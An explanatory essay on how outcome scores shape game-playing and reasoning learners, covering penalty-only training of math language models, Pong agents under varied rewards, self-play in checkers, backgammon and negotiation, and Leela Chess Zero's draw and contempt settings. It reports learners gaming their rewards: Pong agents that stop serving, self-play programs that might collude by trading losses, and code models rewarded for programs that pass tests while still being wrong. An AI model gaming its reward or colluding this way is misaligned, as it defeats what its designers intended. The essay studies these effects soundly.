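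A positive constant is useful when the learner can't explore, such as when it has to learn from a fixed record of old games. It may then overestimate a move that isn't in the record, and it can't try the move to correct the error. The constant makes this less likely by making the starting values pessimistic.

Sun and colleagues assume that adding the constant doesn't change the best policy, which is true for tasks that never end. In games of varying length, though, a constant per move can make a quick loss better than a draw, as an earlier section showed. In tic-tac-toe it is safer to add the constant only to the three outcome scores, or to change the starting estimates instead. Another drawback, which Schaul and colleagues mention, is that a network has to learn how long each episode will last before it can predict the total of the constants.

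If used for Q-learning, Fogel's three sets of scores would also encourage different amounts of exploration. A draw is worth 0 in all three, so a learner whose estimates start at 0 initially values every move as a draw. That estimate is optimistic under the loss-heavy scores, where a draw is nearly as good as a win, and pessimistic under the win-heavy scores, where a draw is nearly as bad as a loss. The learner with a heavy loss penalty would drop a move after one loss and try others, while the learner with a large reward for winning might settle for the first move that won occasionally. If the learner with the heavy penalty improved faster, an experimenter might credit the penalty when the starting values were responsible.

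### Learning from penalties alone

The most direct recent evidence on rewards and penalties comes from language models that solve mathematics problems. A program checks the final answer, and training normally gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the two scores separately. One version of the training only made right answers more likely, and the other only made wrong answers less likely.

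They trained a model with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers to each problem. Then they tested how often a single answer was right, and how often at least one of 256 answers was right, which shows whether the model still has a variety of approaches. These are the results on the test problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Training | Single answer right | At least one of 256 right |
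|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of their usual size | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Penalties alone did about as well as the standard method on single answers and kept all of the model's original variety. Rewards alone raised accuracy quickly at first, but it soon levelled off and the other methods overtook it. On AIME 2025, a harder set of problems, rewards did slightly better on single answers (11.6% against 10.0%). Penalties did better over 256 answers (53.3% against 43.3%), though that gap is only three problems out of 30.

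These results are surprising because making right answers more likely is the same goal as making wrong answers less likely, since the two probabilities add up to 1. The scores {+1 for right, 0 for wrong} and {0 for right, −1 for wrong} differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the average step of a policy-gradient method. The difference in results must come from training on a limited sample of answers in steps of limited size, or from differences in how the researchers implemented the two versions.

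The draw bonus in MENACE suggests how sampling could have this effect. When every opening drew, adding a bead each time made some openings more common than others by chance. Rewarding right answers likewise favours the ones that happened to come up, at the expense of those that didn't. Zhu and colleagues worked out the effect on single words. Suppose a model chooses between three continuations with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the first two lead to right answers. By their formula, one large step that rewards the first gives 69%, 23% and 8%, while one that penalises the third gives 61%, 30% and 9%. The total for the two right continuations is about the same either way, but the reward cuts the second by almost a quarter, while the penalty leaves it at 30%.

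Penalties also stop when the mistakes stop, while rewards keep pushing the model towards answers it already gets right. But penalties can only shift the model towards other things it already does. If all its likely answers are wrong, making them less likely gives it little information about what to do instead. The Qwen models were already good at mathematics, whereas a tic-tac-toe network with random weights would start with much less skill.

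Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of steps with penalties alone, but not when they kept a small reward. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training on only right or only wrong answers did worse than training on both. More weight on right answers raised the training reward faster but reduced variety, while more weight on wrong answers encouraged exploration but slowed improvement. The weights were applied to the advantages after normalisation. If they had been applied to the scores, normalisation would have cancelled them.

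The case for penalties is stronger when the rewards are unreliable, as in programming, where a program that fails a test has a bug but one that passes may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the tests were incorrect, depending on the set of problems. They trained models only on the failures, and reduced the penalties in groups where most attempts failed. If every attempt failed, they applied no penalty, because the group contained nothing better for the model to move towards. On five sets of coding, logic and mathematics problems, the smaller of their two models found at least one right answer in 16 attempts for an average of 52.9% of problems, compared with 48.9% when trained with GRPO and 46.9% without training. The advantage over GRPO probably depends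 on the false passes, which GRPO rewarded.

The kind of mistake the learner sees also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers. *Beyond Variance* (2026) warns that the effect of emphasising penalties can depend on the setting. It pairs a hard problem, where an occasional success gives a strong reward, with an easy one, where an occasional failure gives a strong penalty.

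Comparing penalties with rewards takes more care in games with draws than in problems with only right and wrong answers. Punishing only losses, with scores of {0, −1, 0} for a win, loss and draw, makes a draw as good as a win, while rewarding only wins, with {+1, 0, 0}, makes a draw as bad as a loss. Switching between them therefore changes the best strategy as well as how the learner reaches it. A fair test in tic-tac-toe could compare {0, −2, −1} with {+2, 0, +1}, which have the same best strategy, using a learner that has no baseline and starts from the same policy each time.

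## What changes when both players are learning?

Fogel's tic-tac-toe networks played against a program that never changed, so the ten points a network could lose for a defeat had no effect on how the program played. When both players are learning, the scores given to one player affect how it learns to play, so they also change the opponent the other faces. Whether the two players' scores add up to zero then starts to matter.

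### Scores that don't add up to zero

As the first section mentioned, two learners have a common interest in drawing if a loss costs more than a win gains, as it does under {+1, −10, 0} and {+1, −2, 0}. For any scores $\{w, l, d\}$, a decisive game totals $w + l$ and a draw totals $2d$, so drawing is better for the pair when

$$2d > w + l$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, two players earn more in total by drawing when a draw is worth more than 1/2 to each. If a draw is worth exactly 1/2, every game has the same total, and the scores are zero-sum apart from a constant. If it is worth less than 1/2, the pair does better by playing decisive games and taking turns to win.

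Players who share an interest in drawing may still not choose to draw. Suppose either player can turn a level chess position into a sharp fight that never ends in a draw. The first player wins the fight with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1 - p$. The first player wants the fight if $p > v$, where $v$ is the draw value, and the second wants it if $1 - p > v$. Under the plain scores, exactly one player wants the fight unless the chances are even. At other draw values, both players want the same thing over a range of $p$.

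| Scores | Average score of two equal players, decisive games only | Average score, draws only | First player's winning chances for which both want the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| {+1, −1, 0} | 0 | 0 | None |
| {+1, −2, 0} | −0.5 | 0 | 33% to 67%, both want the draw |
| {+1, −10, 0} | −4.5 | 0 | 9% to 91%, both want the draw |
| {+10, −1, 0} | 4.5 | 0 | 9% to 91%, both want the fight |
| {3, 0, 1} | 1.5 | 1 | 33% to 67%, both want the fight |

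Two learners with a heavy loss penalty can reach something like an agreed draw without any way to communicate. Each avoids complications because they lower its expected score, whatever the other player intends. But neither will turn down a forced win, because a win still scores more than a draw.

That changes if the training procedure adds the two players' scores together. Suppose an evolutionary algorithm plays each network against itself and uses the total for both sides as its fitness. Under {+1, −10, 0}, a game that X or O wins totals −9, and a draw totals 0. The algorithm therefore selects against winning, and a network that always draws with itself scores higher than any other network, however well the other plays. Under zero-sum scores, every network would get 0, so the algorithm would have no basis for selection.

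Selecting networks by rank weakens their shared incentive to draw, because the population has a fixed number of places. Suppose two equal networks play one game and the algorithm keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. Each has a 50% chance of surviving whether both play for a draw or both play to win, and whether the loss penalty is 1 or 10. In a larger population that plays more games, two networks that draw with each other can still gain on networks that lose other games, so some of the incentive remains. But if every pair drew every game, all the networks would tie and none would be more likely to survive than before. Reinforcement learners don't compete for places, so with a loss penalty of 10, each gets 0 per game by drawing instead of an average of −4.5, however other learners are doing.

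### Two learners play Pong

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) varied the scores for two learners in Pong, a video game in which players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. Each paddle had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the place of a Q-learning table and estimates from the screen image how much reward will follow each action. The two networks learned separately and affected each other only through the game. Each could move its paddle up or down, keep it still, or press "fire", which serves the ball.

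A player that let the ball past always got −1. The player that scored got a reward $\rho$, which the experimenters varied from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25. The game is ordinary zero-sum Pong when $\rho = 1$, but when $\rho = -1$ both players lose a point whenever either misses the ball.

Pong has no draws, but a rally that continues brings no reward, so it plays the same part as a draw that scores 0. Its draw value is

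$$v = \frac{0-(-1)}{\rho-(-1)} = \frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

for $\rho$ above −1. With $\rho = 0.5$ the draw value is 2/3, the same as under {+1, −2, 0}. Fogel's loss-heavy scores correspond to $\rho = 0.1$, which falls between two of the tested settings. With $\rho = 0$, scoring is no better than continuing the rally, and with a negative $\rho$ it is worse.

The networks see every fourth frame of the game, and each frame they see counts as one time step. Each pair of networks trained for 12.5 million time steps and then played ten test games, each to 21 points. The table gives the averages from those games, along with the spread for paddle bounces.

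| Reward for scoring, $\rho$ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.6 ± 0.7 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 ± 0.5 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 ± 0.4 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 ± 0.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 ± 0.4 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 ± 535 | 0.02 | 592 |
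| −1 | 655 ± 543 | 0.01 | 393 |

The number of paddle bounces measures how long a rally lasts. Wall bounces are a rough sign of attacking play, because a ball hit at a sharp angle bounces off the top and bottom walls and is harder to return.

At the cooperative end, the networks sometimes kept the ball going almost indefinitely by moving both paddles to the top edge of the screen and passing the ball straight across. The edge helped because the networks occasionally took random actions, and a paddle there could drift in only one direction. When a paddle did drift, it moved back on the next step. The number of bounces had a spread of more than 500 because the players reached this arrangement in some games but not in others.

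The change from competition to cooperation is very uneven. Rallies get shorter as $\rho$ falls from 0.5 to 0, then lengthen slightly, and become about 65 times as long as $\rho$ falls from −0.5 to −0.75. Wall bounces are most common at 0.25, not at 1.

### Why the players stopped serving

The player that has just scored has to serve. When $\rho$ is 0 or less, a new rally can't bring either player a positive reward but can bring a penalty, so players do best by never serving, and the networks learned this. In the test games, 1% of actions were random, and one in four of those would be "fire", so a player that never chose to serve would do so by accident about once in 400 frames. This is close to the serving times in the lower half of the table.

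The experimenters wanted cooperative players to keep the ball in play for as long as possible. But the scores depended on missed balls, not time in play, so players could also avoid a bad score by never serving. A reward for each paddle bounce would have matched the intended behaviour better, though it might have encouraged the players to stand where the ball bounces quickly.

The result is more puzzling when $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Two equal players each average $(\rho - 1)/2$ per rally, which is −0.25 when $\rho = 0.5$, so on average they should prefer not to serve here either. Yet they served after 148 frames, far sooner than chance would explain. In the journal version of the study, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) suggest that serving can still be worthwhile at particular moments, such as when the opponent's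 paddle is badly placed.

Inaccurate estimates may be another reason. In the zero-sum game, both networks usually predicted a future reward of around 0.5, although the true average for two equal players is about 0. Q-learning is prone to overestimating rewards because it always uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. If the networks overestimated by as much at $\rho = 0.5$, starting a rally would have seemed worthwhile even when it was bad for both of them on average. Tampuu and colleagues thought that more accurate estimates might produce clear cooperation at higher values of $\rho$.

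### Why a shared interest wasn't enough

An endless rally is better for the pair than a decisive one at every value of $\rho$ below 1, but endless rallies appeared only at −0.75 and −1. This makes sense for positive values, because a player with a good chance to score gains by taking it. The 2017 version explains the negative values in terms of skill. At $\rho = -0.25$, players who could keep the ball going forever should do so. But if someone is going to miss soon anyway, each player would rather lose 0.25 by scoring than lose 1 by missing, so both still have a reason to attack. The difference between scoring and missing is only 0.25 at $\rho = -0.75$, and it disappears at −1.

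The players therefore have to be good at cooperating before cooperation is their best choice, which probably explains the sudden jump. While rallies are short, attacking is sensible and the players get little practice at long ones. Once they can sustain a rally, attacking becomes a mistake.

The size of the rewards may also have distorted the 2015 results. At $\rho = 0$, the reward is −1 for a miss and 0 for scoring, so the absolute values add up to 1, compared with 2 at $\rho = 1$ or −1. Smaller rewards might slow learning, so the short rallies around $\rho = 0$ could partly reflect less skilful players. In the 2017 version, Tampuu and colleagues scaled each pair of rewards to make these sums equal. Wall bounces then stayed high for all positive values of $\rho$ and tended to fall as $\rho$ went from 0 to −1, which is closer to what one would expect from the rewards. The players again avoided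 serving whenever $\rho$ was 0 or less.

Neither version reports how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The ten games test the same trained networks, so the spread in the table measures how consistently those networks play, not how often training at that value of $\rho$ produces similar players. This matters less for the jump from 6 bounces to 410 than for the peak in wall bounces at 0.25.

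### Checkers players that evolved together

After tic-tac-toe, Chellapilla and Fogel evolved networks to play checkers against each other rather than against a fixed program. A network scored +1 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a draw, values that Chellapilla and Fogel called "somewhat arbitrary". The draw value is 2/3, so two networks had a higher combined score if they drew (0) than if one of them won (−1). But the algorithm selected networks by the rank of their total scores, which weakened any incentive to draw.

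The scores also affected the networks' totals in a way that had nothing to do with how they played. Each of the 30 networks played five games as red against randomly picked opponents and was also scored whenever another network picked it, so some networks played more games than others. Two equal networks average −0.5 each per decisive game, so if half the games end in draws, an average network loses a quarter of a point for every extra game it plays. If others picked it eight times instead of five, it would finish about 0.75 points lower. That difference is small compared with the luck in ten or so games of checkers, but it would be zero under {+1, −1, 0}.

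A round robin, in which every network plays every other, removes this bias. In *Investigating Evolutionary Checkers by Incorporating Individual and Social Learning*, Al-Khateeb (2011) rebuilt the checkers system and replaced the random choice of opponents with a round robin. When the best players from the two versions met, the round-robin player won as red and drew as white. Removing the bias is unlikely to be the main reason for this result, since a round robin also gives every network the same opponents and takes at least 435 games per generation for 30 networks, instead of 150.

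Al-Khateeb's other experiments kept the outcome scores the same and changed the networks' inputs, how far ahead they searched and how they learned from each other. Deeper search had a large effect, as did adding the difference in piece counts as an input. It is hard to guess from these results whether a loss penalty of 1 or 10 would have produced a noticeably different checkers player. Anyone comparing penalties would also want to keep the number of games per network constant.

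### Players that can draw only with each other

Two learners can settle into drawing even under zero-sum scores. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, describe this as a common failure of self-play. Programs that train against themselves often develop odd, fragile strategies that draw with each other but do badly against people and other programs.

Suppose that in tic-tac-toe X always opens in the centre, O always replies in a corner, and both know how to draw from there. Neither has any reason to change. Their long record of draws covers only a tiny part of the game, even though it looks like perfect play. O may never have faced a corner opening. When a new opponent opens at 1, O might reply at 3, which lets the opponent force a win, as in the fork game from the first section.

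Pollack and Blair describe the problem as a second game between a teacher and a student. The teacher tries to expose the student's mistakes, and the student tries to avoid having them exposed. In self-play, the same program plays both roles. If it always draws with itself, the teacher has stopped asking difficult questions and the student's mistakes stay hidden, so neither changes. They call this a "mediocre stable state" and compare it to a classroom where the student gets every answer right and rewards the teacher for not asking anything harder.

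The learning rules from the previous section can make such a state more stable. With a baseline, a player that always draws stops changing. MENACE's draw bonus is worse, because two MENACE machines playing each other would become more and more likely to repeat whichever drawing line they found first. A heavy loss penalty further discourages leaving that line, because trying unfamiliar moves leads to losses before it leads to wins.

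Banning draws may not solve the problem. Pollack and Blair point out that a program playing itself could take turns throwing games, so the two sides would appear to compete while cooperating. Under {+1, −1, 0}, this gives both sides the same average as drawing, so the scores don't favour it. Under {+10, −1, 0}, it gives each side an average of 4.5 points per game instead of 0. A large reward for winning could therefore increase what learners gain by colluding.

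TD-Gammon, the backgammon program in the paper's title, learned by self-play in the early 1990s and became one of the best players in the world. Pollack and Blair suspected that much of its success came from the nature of backgammon. The game has no draws, the dice put players in positions they wouldn't otherwise reach, and one lucky roll can reverse the likely result until late in the game. These features make it hard for a player to arrange a safe, repetitive game.

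They tested this by replacing TD-Gammon's learning method with a very crude one. A network with 3,980 weights, all starting at 0, played a slightly changed copy of itself. If the copy won at least three games out of four, the network's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. The threshold later rose to five out of six and then seven out of eight. After 100,000 generations the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong program that had learned from human experts' preferences. It was much weaker than TD-Gammon at its best, but the result suggests that self-play in backgammon can work without a sophisticated learning method. The experiment didn't directly test whether the dice prevent collusion, which would require a version of backgammon without them.

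For games like tic-tac-toe, Pollack and Blair mention several ways to break up the repetition, including training a population instead of one player, choosing some moves at random, and forcing the opening moves. Fogel's schedule of eight replies is an example of forced opening moves. All of these methods put the learner into positions it would otherwise have avoided, and none requires changing the outcome scores.

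Self-play can also produce stronger players than training against a fixed program. In the 2017 Pong study, Tampuu and colleagues played a network trained against another learner against one trained on the game's built-in opponent. The first won by an average score of 21 to 2. It also beat three of four new hand-written programs and lost narrowly to the strongest, while the second lost to all four. The second network had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, which helped little against other opponents. Pong's players had to deal with a fast ball and each other's random actions, so they probably couldn't repeat one safe game as easily as tic-tac-toe players can.

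### Changing the scores in a negotiation

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied the degree of competition between two copies of a language model. The copies had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each. They discussed the division in ordinary language, and then each submitted a private proposal. If the proposals didn't match, both scored 0.

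If the items a player receives are worth $X$ to it, and the other player's items are worth $Y$ to the other player, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

With $\lambda = 1$ both players are scored on their combined total, with $\lambda = 0$ each is scored only on its own items, and with $\lambda = -1$ the game is zero-sum. Like $\rho$ in Pong, $\lambda$ changes the scores but not the rules.

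The model was GPT-3.5, which is now old and was bad at the game before training. In each of up to ten rounds, it played 500 games against itself and then trained on the conversations that had earned above-average rewards. Its average score against a copy of itself rose from 0.7 to 12.1 when the players shared rewards, and from 0.4 to 5.8 when each was rewarded only for its own items. Its score with people also rose, from 4.6 to 11.6 with shared rewards and from 0.8 to 4.9 with separate ones. Much of the gain came from learning to follow the rules and reach a deal. Deals rose from 7% of self-play games to over 90% in both cases, and Liao and colleagues saw little sign that the model had learned clever negotiating tactics.

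In the zero-sum version, the model got better at reaching deals with its copies but didn't improve against GPT-4, and it regularly failed to reach deals with people. This looks like the fragile self-play that Pollack and Blair described, but the game's scoring also discouraged deals. If a deal gives one player 6 points' worth of items and the other 4, their rewards are +2 and −2. The second player would do better to submit a proposal that doesn't match and get 0. Two players who understood the scores would agree only to equal deals, and would gain nothing from those. So few games had positive rewards that Liao and colleagues also trained the model on deals that scored 0. The model was then learning to make agreements it had no incentive to make, so competition alone can't explain the poor results.

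### The same payoffs, different results

In Pong and tic-tac-toe, the scores narrow down what two learners might do but don't determine it. The same is true in the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where two players choose at the same time, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, although both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

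A drawn game can have the same structure. Suppose two players each decide whether to attack or play quietly. Two quiet players draw. If one attacks, it wins 80% of the time and loses otherwise, and if both attack, each wins half the time. These are the first player's average scores:

| Scores | Both quiet | Attacks a quiet player | Quiet against an attacker | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {+1, −1, 0} | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
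| {+1, −2, 0} | 0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| {+1, −10, 0} | 0 | −1.2 | −7.8 | −4.5 |

Under the plain scores, each player should attack, and the pair does no worse as a result. Under {+1, −2, 0}, the scores that Chellapilla and Fogel used for checkers, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each should still attack, but both end up with −0.5 instead of 0. With a loss penalty of 10, a player no longer gains by attacking a quiet opponent, so two quiet players have no reason to change. Two attackers have no reason to change either, because going quiet alone would be even worse. The result then depends on where the learners start, so a heavier penalty makes peaceful draws possible here but doesn't guarantee them.

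Playing many rounds has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma itself. If the players don't know when the game will end, they can each cooperate for as long as the other does, and neither gains by defecting if the game is likely to go on long enough. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing, because cooperating alone lowers a player's score. The payoffs allow both results, and which one occurs depends on the learners.

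Paul Harrald and David Fogel evolved neural networks to play a version of the game in which players could cooperate to any degree, not just fully or not at all. With the same payoff function, small networks never evolved cooperation, while larger ones sometimes did. This is probably because lasting cooperation requires a player to respond to what the other has done, and a very small network may not be able to represent a suitable response. Someone who had tried only small networks might have concluded that the payoffs ruled out cooperation.

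Changing the payoffs can still make a large difference. Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the payoffs themselves, looking for ones that would lead two reinforcement learners to cooperate quickly. The payoffs had to keep the game a prisoner's dilemma. If $T$ is the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ for cooperating together, $P$ for defecting together and $S$ for cooperating alone, the usual conditions are

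$$T > R > P > S \quad\text{and}\quad 2R > T + S$$

The second condition makes steady cooperation better than taking turns defecting. Fixing the zero point and the unit leaves two of these four payoffs free to choose, compared with only one of the three scores for wins, losses and draws. This gives a designer more room to help the learners while keeping the same dilemma.

Even the choice of zero point can help learners cooperate. Suppose two simple learners each estimate the payoff from cooperating and from defecting. Both estimates start at 0, and each learner usually picks the action with the higher one. If both happen to defect first, each gets 1, so defecting looks better than cooperating and they keep doing it. Subtracting 2 from every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged, but defecting together now brings −1. Cooperating then looks better, so both switch to it, get +1 each and continue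 until one of them tries defecting at random and gets 3. Whether cooperation survives that depends on how strongly one good result changes the estimates and how soon the other learner responds.

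## Can a strong chess program be made to seek or avoid draws?

The learners described so far received their outcome scores during training, so trying a new draw value meant training a new player. Some trained chess programs can use a new draw value when choosing moves, without retraining. This works only if the program predicts draws separately from wins and losses.

### Changing the draw value after training

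AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess through self-play in 2017, has a network that gives each position a single value instead of predicting draws separately. The value is the expected result, with a draw counted as half a win. On a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, a value of 0.557 could mean a 39.5% chance of winning, a 32.4% chance of drawing and a 28.1% chance of losing. It could also mean an 11.4% chance of winning, an 88.6% chance of drawing and no chance of losing. Both positions get the same value, even though someone who badly wants to avoid losing should treat them very differently.

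Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, is a free program that volunteers built using AlphaZero's published method. Its developers added separate predictions for wins, draws and losses in February 2019. Every network since July 2019 has made them, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*. If the network predicts probabilities $W$, $D$ and $L$ for a position, its expected score at a draw value of $v$ is

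$$E(v) = W + vD$$

This is the formula from the section on best strategies, applied to predictions for one position instead of results over many games. The first position above has an expected score of $0.395 + 0.324v$, which is better than a guaranteed draw if the draw value $v$ is below 0.58. The program should play on under {+1, −1, 0} and take the draw under {+1, −10, 0}. From the second position, where it can't lose, it should play on at any draw value below 1. All of these choices use the same network and differ only in the last step of the calculation.

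TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the previous section, used separate predictions for different outcomes long before Leela. In backgammon, a player who wins before the opponent has removed any pieces wins a *gammon*, which counts double. TD-Gammon's network estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon, and the program weighted these estimates by what each outcome was worth. A player who needs only one more point to win a match gains nothing extra from a gammon, and separate estimates make it easy to adjust for that.

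The adjustment is only approximate, because the predictions come from games between players who counted a draw as half a win. If those players usually repeated moves in some position, the network will predict a draw there, even if a player who wanted to win could have avoided the repetition. Searching ahead corrects some of this, since the program applies the new draw value to every position it examines. But the predictions at the end of the search still come from training, as do the network's suggestions about which moves to examine first.

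### The draw score and Armageddon

Leela's developers added a *draw score* setting in March 2020. On Leela's internal scale, a win is +1 and a loss is −1, so a draw score of $d$ corresponds to a draw value of

$$v = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

Leela Chess Zero's draw-score setting originally had several parts, and the first release had a bug in them, according to *Lc0 v0.24 has been released!* (2020). The setting is now a single number, White's score for a draw. Black gets the negative of that number, so the game stays zero-sum.

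A draw score of −1 gives *Armageddon* scoring, which chess tournaments sometimes use to break ties. A draw counts as a win for Black, and White usually gets extra time to compensate. The scores for a win, loss and draw are {1, 0, 0} for White and {1, 0, 1} for Black. Before the setting existed, a tester in the forum thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess* saw little point in trying Leela on an Armageddon variant, because there was no way to make the program play for wins as White and draws as Black.

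The developers also changed the reward during training. In a test run called T71.5, Leela played only Armageddon games, so its network learned from games in which White needed to win.

Neither change worked very well. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, by Leela Chess Zero's developers, reports that the draw score had no big effect on which openings Leela chose, and that its Armageddon performance suffered because White had too little chance of beating a strong engine from the normal starting position. This probably made training harder too, because if Black gets the full point in nearly every game, the results give the learner little information about which of White's moves were better.

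### Why a new draw value may change so little

Suppose a program is choosing between a quiet opening and a sharp one. The difference between their expected scores is

$$E_{\text{quiet}} - E_{\text{sharp}} = (W_{\text{quiet}} - W_{\text{sharp}}) + v\,(D_{\text{quiet}} - D_{\text{sharp}})$$

Changing $v$ affects this difference only to the extent that the two openings have different draw rates. If both lead to a draw 90% of the time, a lower draw value reduces their scores equally and the choice stays the same. Here are two made-up cases, with results given as percentages of wins, draws and losses:

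| Players | Quiet opening | Sharp opening | Quiet opening's lead over 100 games, draw value 1/2 | Lead with draw value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect | 5 / 92 / 3 | 6 / 88 / 6 | 1 point | −1 point |
| Average | 35 / 35 / 30 | 42 / 18 / 40 | 1.5 points | −7 points |

The near-perfect players should switch to the sharp opening only when the draw value falls below 0.25, and even at 0 they gain only one extra win per 100 games. The average players should switch below about 0.41 and can gain seven. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, perfect players would draw every game with either opening, and the two openings would score the same at any draw value between 0 and 1.

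Top engines are close to that limit. In 2021 tests of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, against a nearly identical version of itself, 83% of the 72,904 faster games and 93% of the 45,168 slower ones were draws. Organisers of engine matches get more decisive games by starting from openings in which one side is already close to winning. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, with colours reversed. These openings put the engines in positions where a mistake matters, which changing the draw value can't do if they never choose to enter them.

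### Contempt as a model of the opponent

The *contempt* feature that Leela's developers released in 2023 changes the predicted probabilities of a win, draw and loss, and leaves the draw value at 1/2. The user enters the program's assumed rating and its advantage over the opponent, both in Elo points. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above another should score about 91% against them. Leela then adjusts the probabilities for each position to its estimates for players of those strengths.

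A simplified example shows why this favours complicated positions. Suppose that against an equal opponent, a quiet move leads to 5% wins, 90% draws and 5% losses, and a sharp move leads to 25% wins, 45% draws and 30% losses. The quiet move scores 0.5 and the sharp one 0.475. Now suppose the opponent is weaker, so that the odds of winning a decisive game are three times as high, but the draw rates stay the same. The quiet move's score rises only to 0.525, because 90% of its games are still draws, while the sharp move's rises to about 0.62.

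A low draw value could also make the program choose the sharp move, but it would do so against every opponent. With contempt, the program takes the risk only if its model predicts a better ordinary score against this particular opponent. Leela's model also predicts fewer draws at lower ratings, which widens the differences between openings. The same rating advantage has less effect when both players are stronger, for much the same reason that the draw score has little effect between engines.

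The grandmaster Matthew Sadler used Leela's contempt setting to look for surprising openings against opponents rated 400 points lower. Some of its suggestions were moves that other engines would consider bad, so he had Leela play the resulting positions with the same setting. Negative contempt finds solid lines against a much stronger player. Sadler pointed out that playing wildly isn't always the best way to beat a weaker opponent, because the best approach depends on what each player is good at.

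The results also depend on how well the ratings are calibrated. According to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt*, users of the first version who wanted to simulate a 2700-rated player against a 2300-rated one should have entered 2750 and 2550. The developers had fitted the rating model to engine matches, where ratings behave differently. They estimated that Sadler's settings simulated roughly 2300 against 1950. In the next version, they corrected the model and fixed a bug that had weakened contempt for some networks. Even with the right ratings, the feature doesn't change which moves the network suggests first, so they recommend searching at least 10,000 positions before relying on the choice of move.

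Leela Chess Zero's draw score and contempt settings were both still available in April 2026. *Engine parameters* lists a default of 0 for draw score, and a default of 0 for contempt unless the chess interface supplies a rating difference. A status update from the developers that month, reposted by Jung (2026) in *Lc0 Status Update*, mentions no new work on either setting.

The developers have used contempt against opponents who really are weaker. They set it to 0 for the final of a major engine tournament, while a bot that started its games against people without one of its knights had a contempt of 450 and a draw score of 0, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*.

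Stockfish's developers removed its contempt setting in June 2021. They had tried to make it work with their new neural-network evaluation, but "nothing really worked", according to the change note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021).

### Searching as if the opponent will miss things

Contempt adjusts the predictions, but the search still assumes that the opponent will find the best replies. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes that assumption instead.

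Leela looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, adding one position, or *node*, at a time. It chooses which move to follow by combining the move's average result so far with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It chooses the opponent's moves the same way, so as the tree grows, most of its visits go to the opponent's best replies, including ones a person would probably miss.

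In search-contempt, the program searches normally for its own moves. In each position where the opponent is to move, it searches normally for a fixed number of visits, then picks all later replies at random, in the proportions in which it tried them during those visits. The reward stays the same.

Suppose the program can set a trap. In its first ten visits to the position after the trap is set, the search tries a natural-looking capture by the opponent six times and a quiet defence four times. Deeper search shows that the capture loses, giving the program a score of 1, while the defence gives the program an expected score of only 0.1. An ordinary search would move nearly all its visits to the defence, so it would value the trap at about 0.1. Search-contempt keeps choosing the capture 60% of the time, so it values the trap at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the best alternative is worth 0.2,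 only search-contempt will set the trap.

Joshi tested this in queen-odds chess, where the program starts without its queen. These are its win percentages against a fixed opponent:

| Nodes searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Joshi doesn't say how many games these percentages are based on, but it is striking that ordinary search does worse with 20,000 nodes than with 800. A program without a queen is losing against good play, and a deeper search finds more of that good play. Kaufman gives the same explanation in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, saying that the program was finding too many good moves for the other side.

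Search-contempt also reduces draws when two copies of the program play normal chess. Joshi ran 100 games at each of several settings, with 1,000 nodes per move. Ordinary search with little randomness gave about 0.05 decisive games for every draw, or roughly 95 draws in 100. Freezing the replies after five visits raised the ratio to 1.38, or about 42 draws in 100, though with only 100 games the true ratio could easily be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.1. Freezing them after a single visit raised the measured ratio above 2.5.

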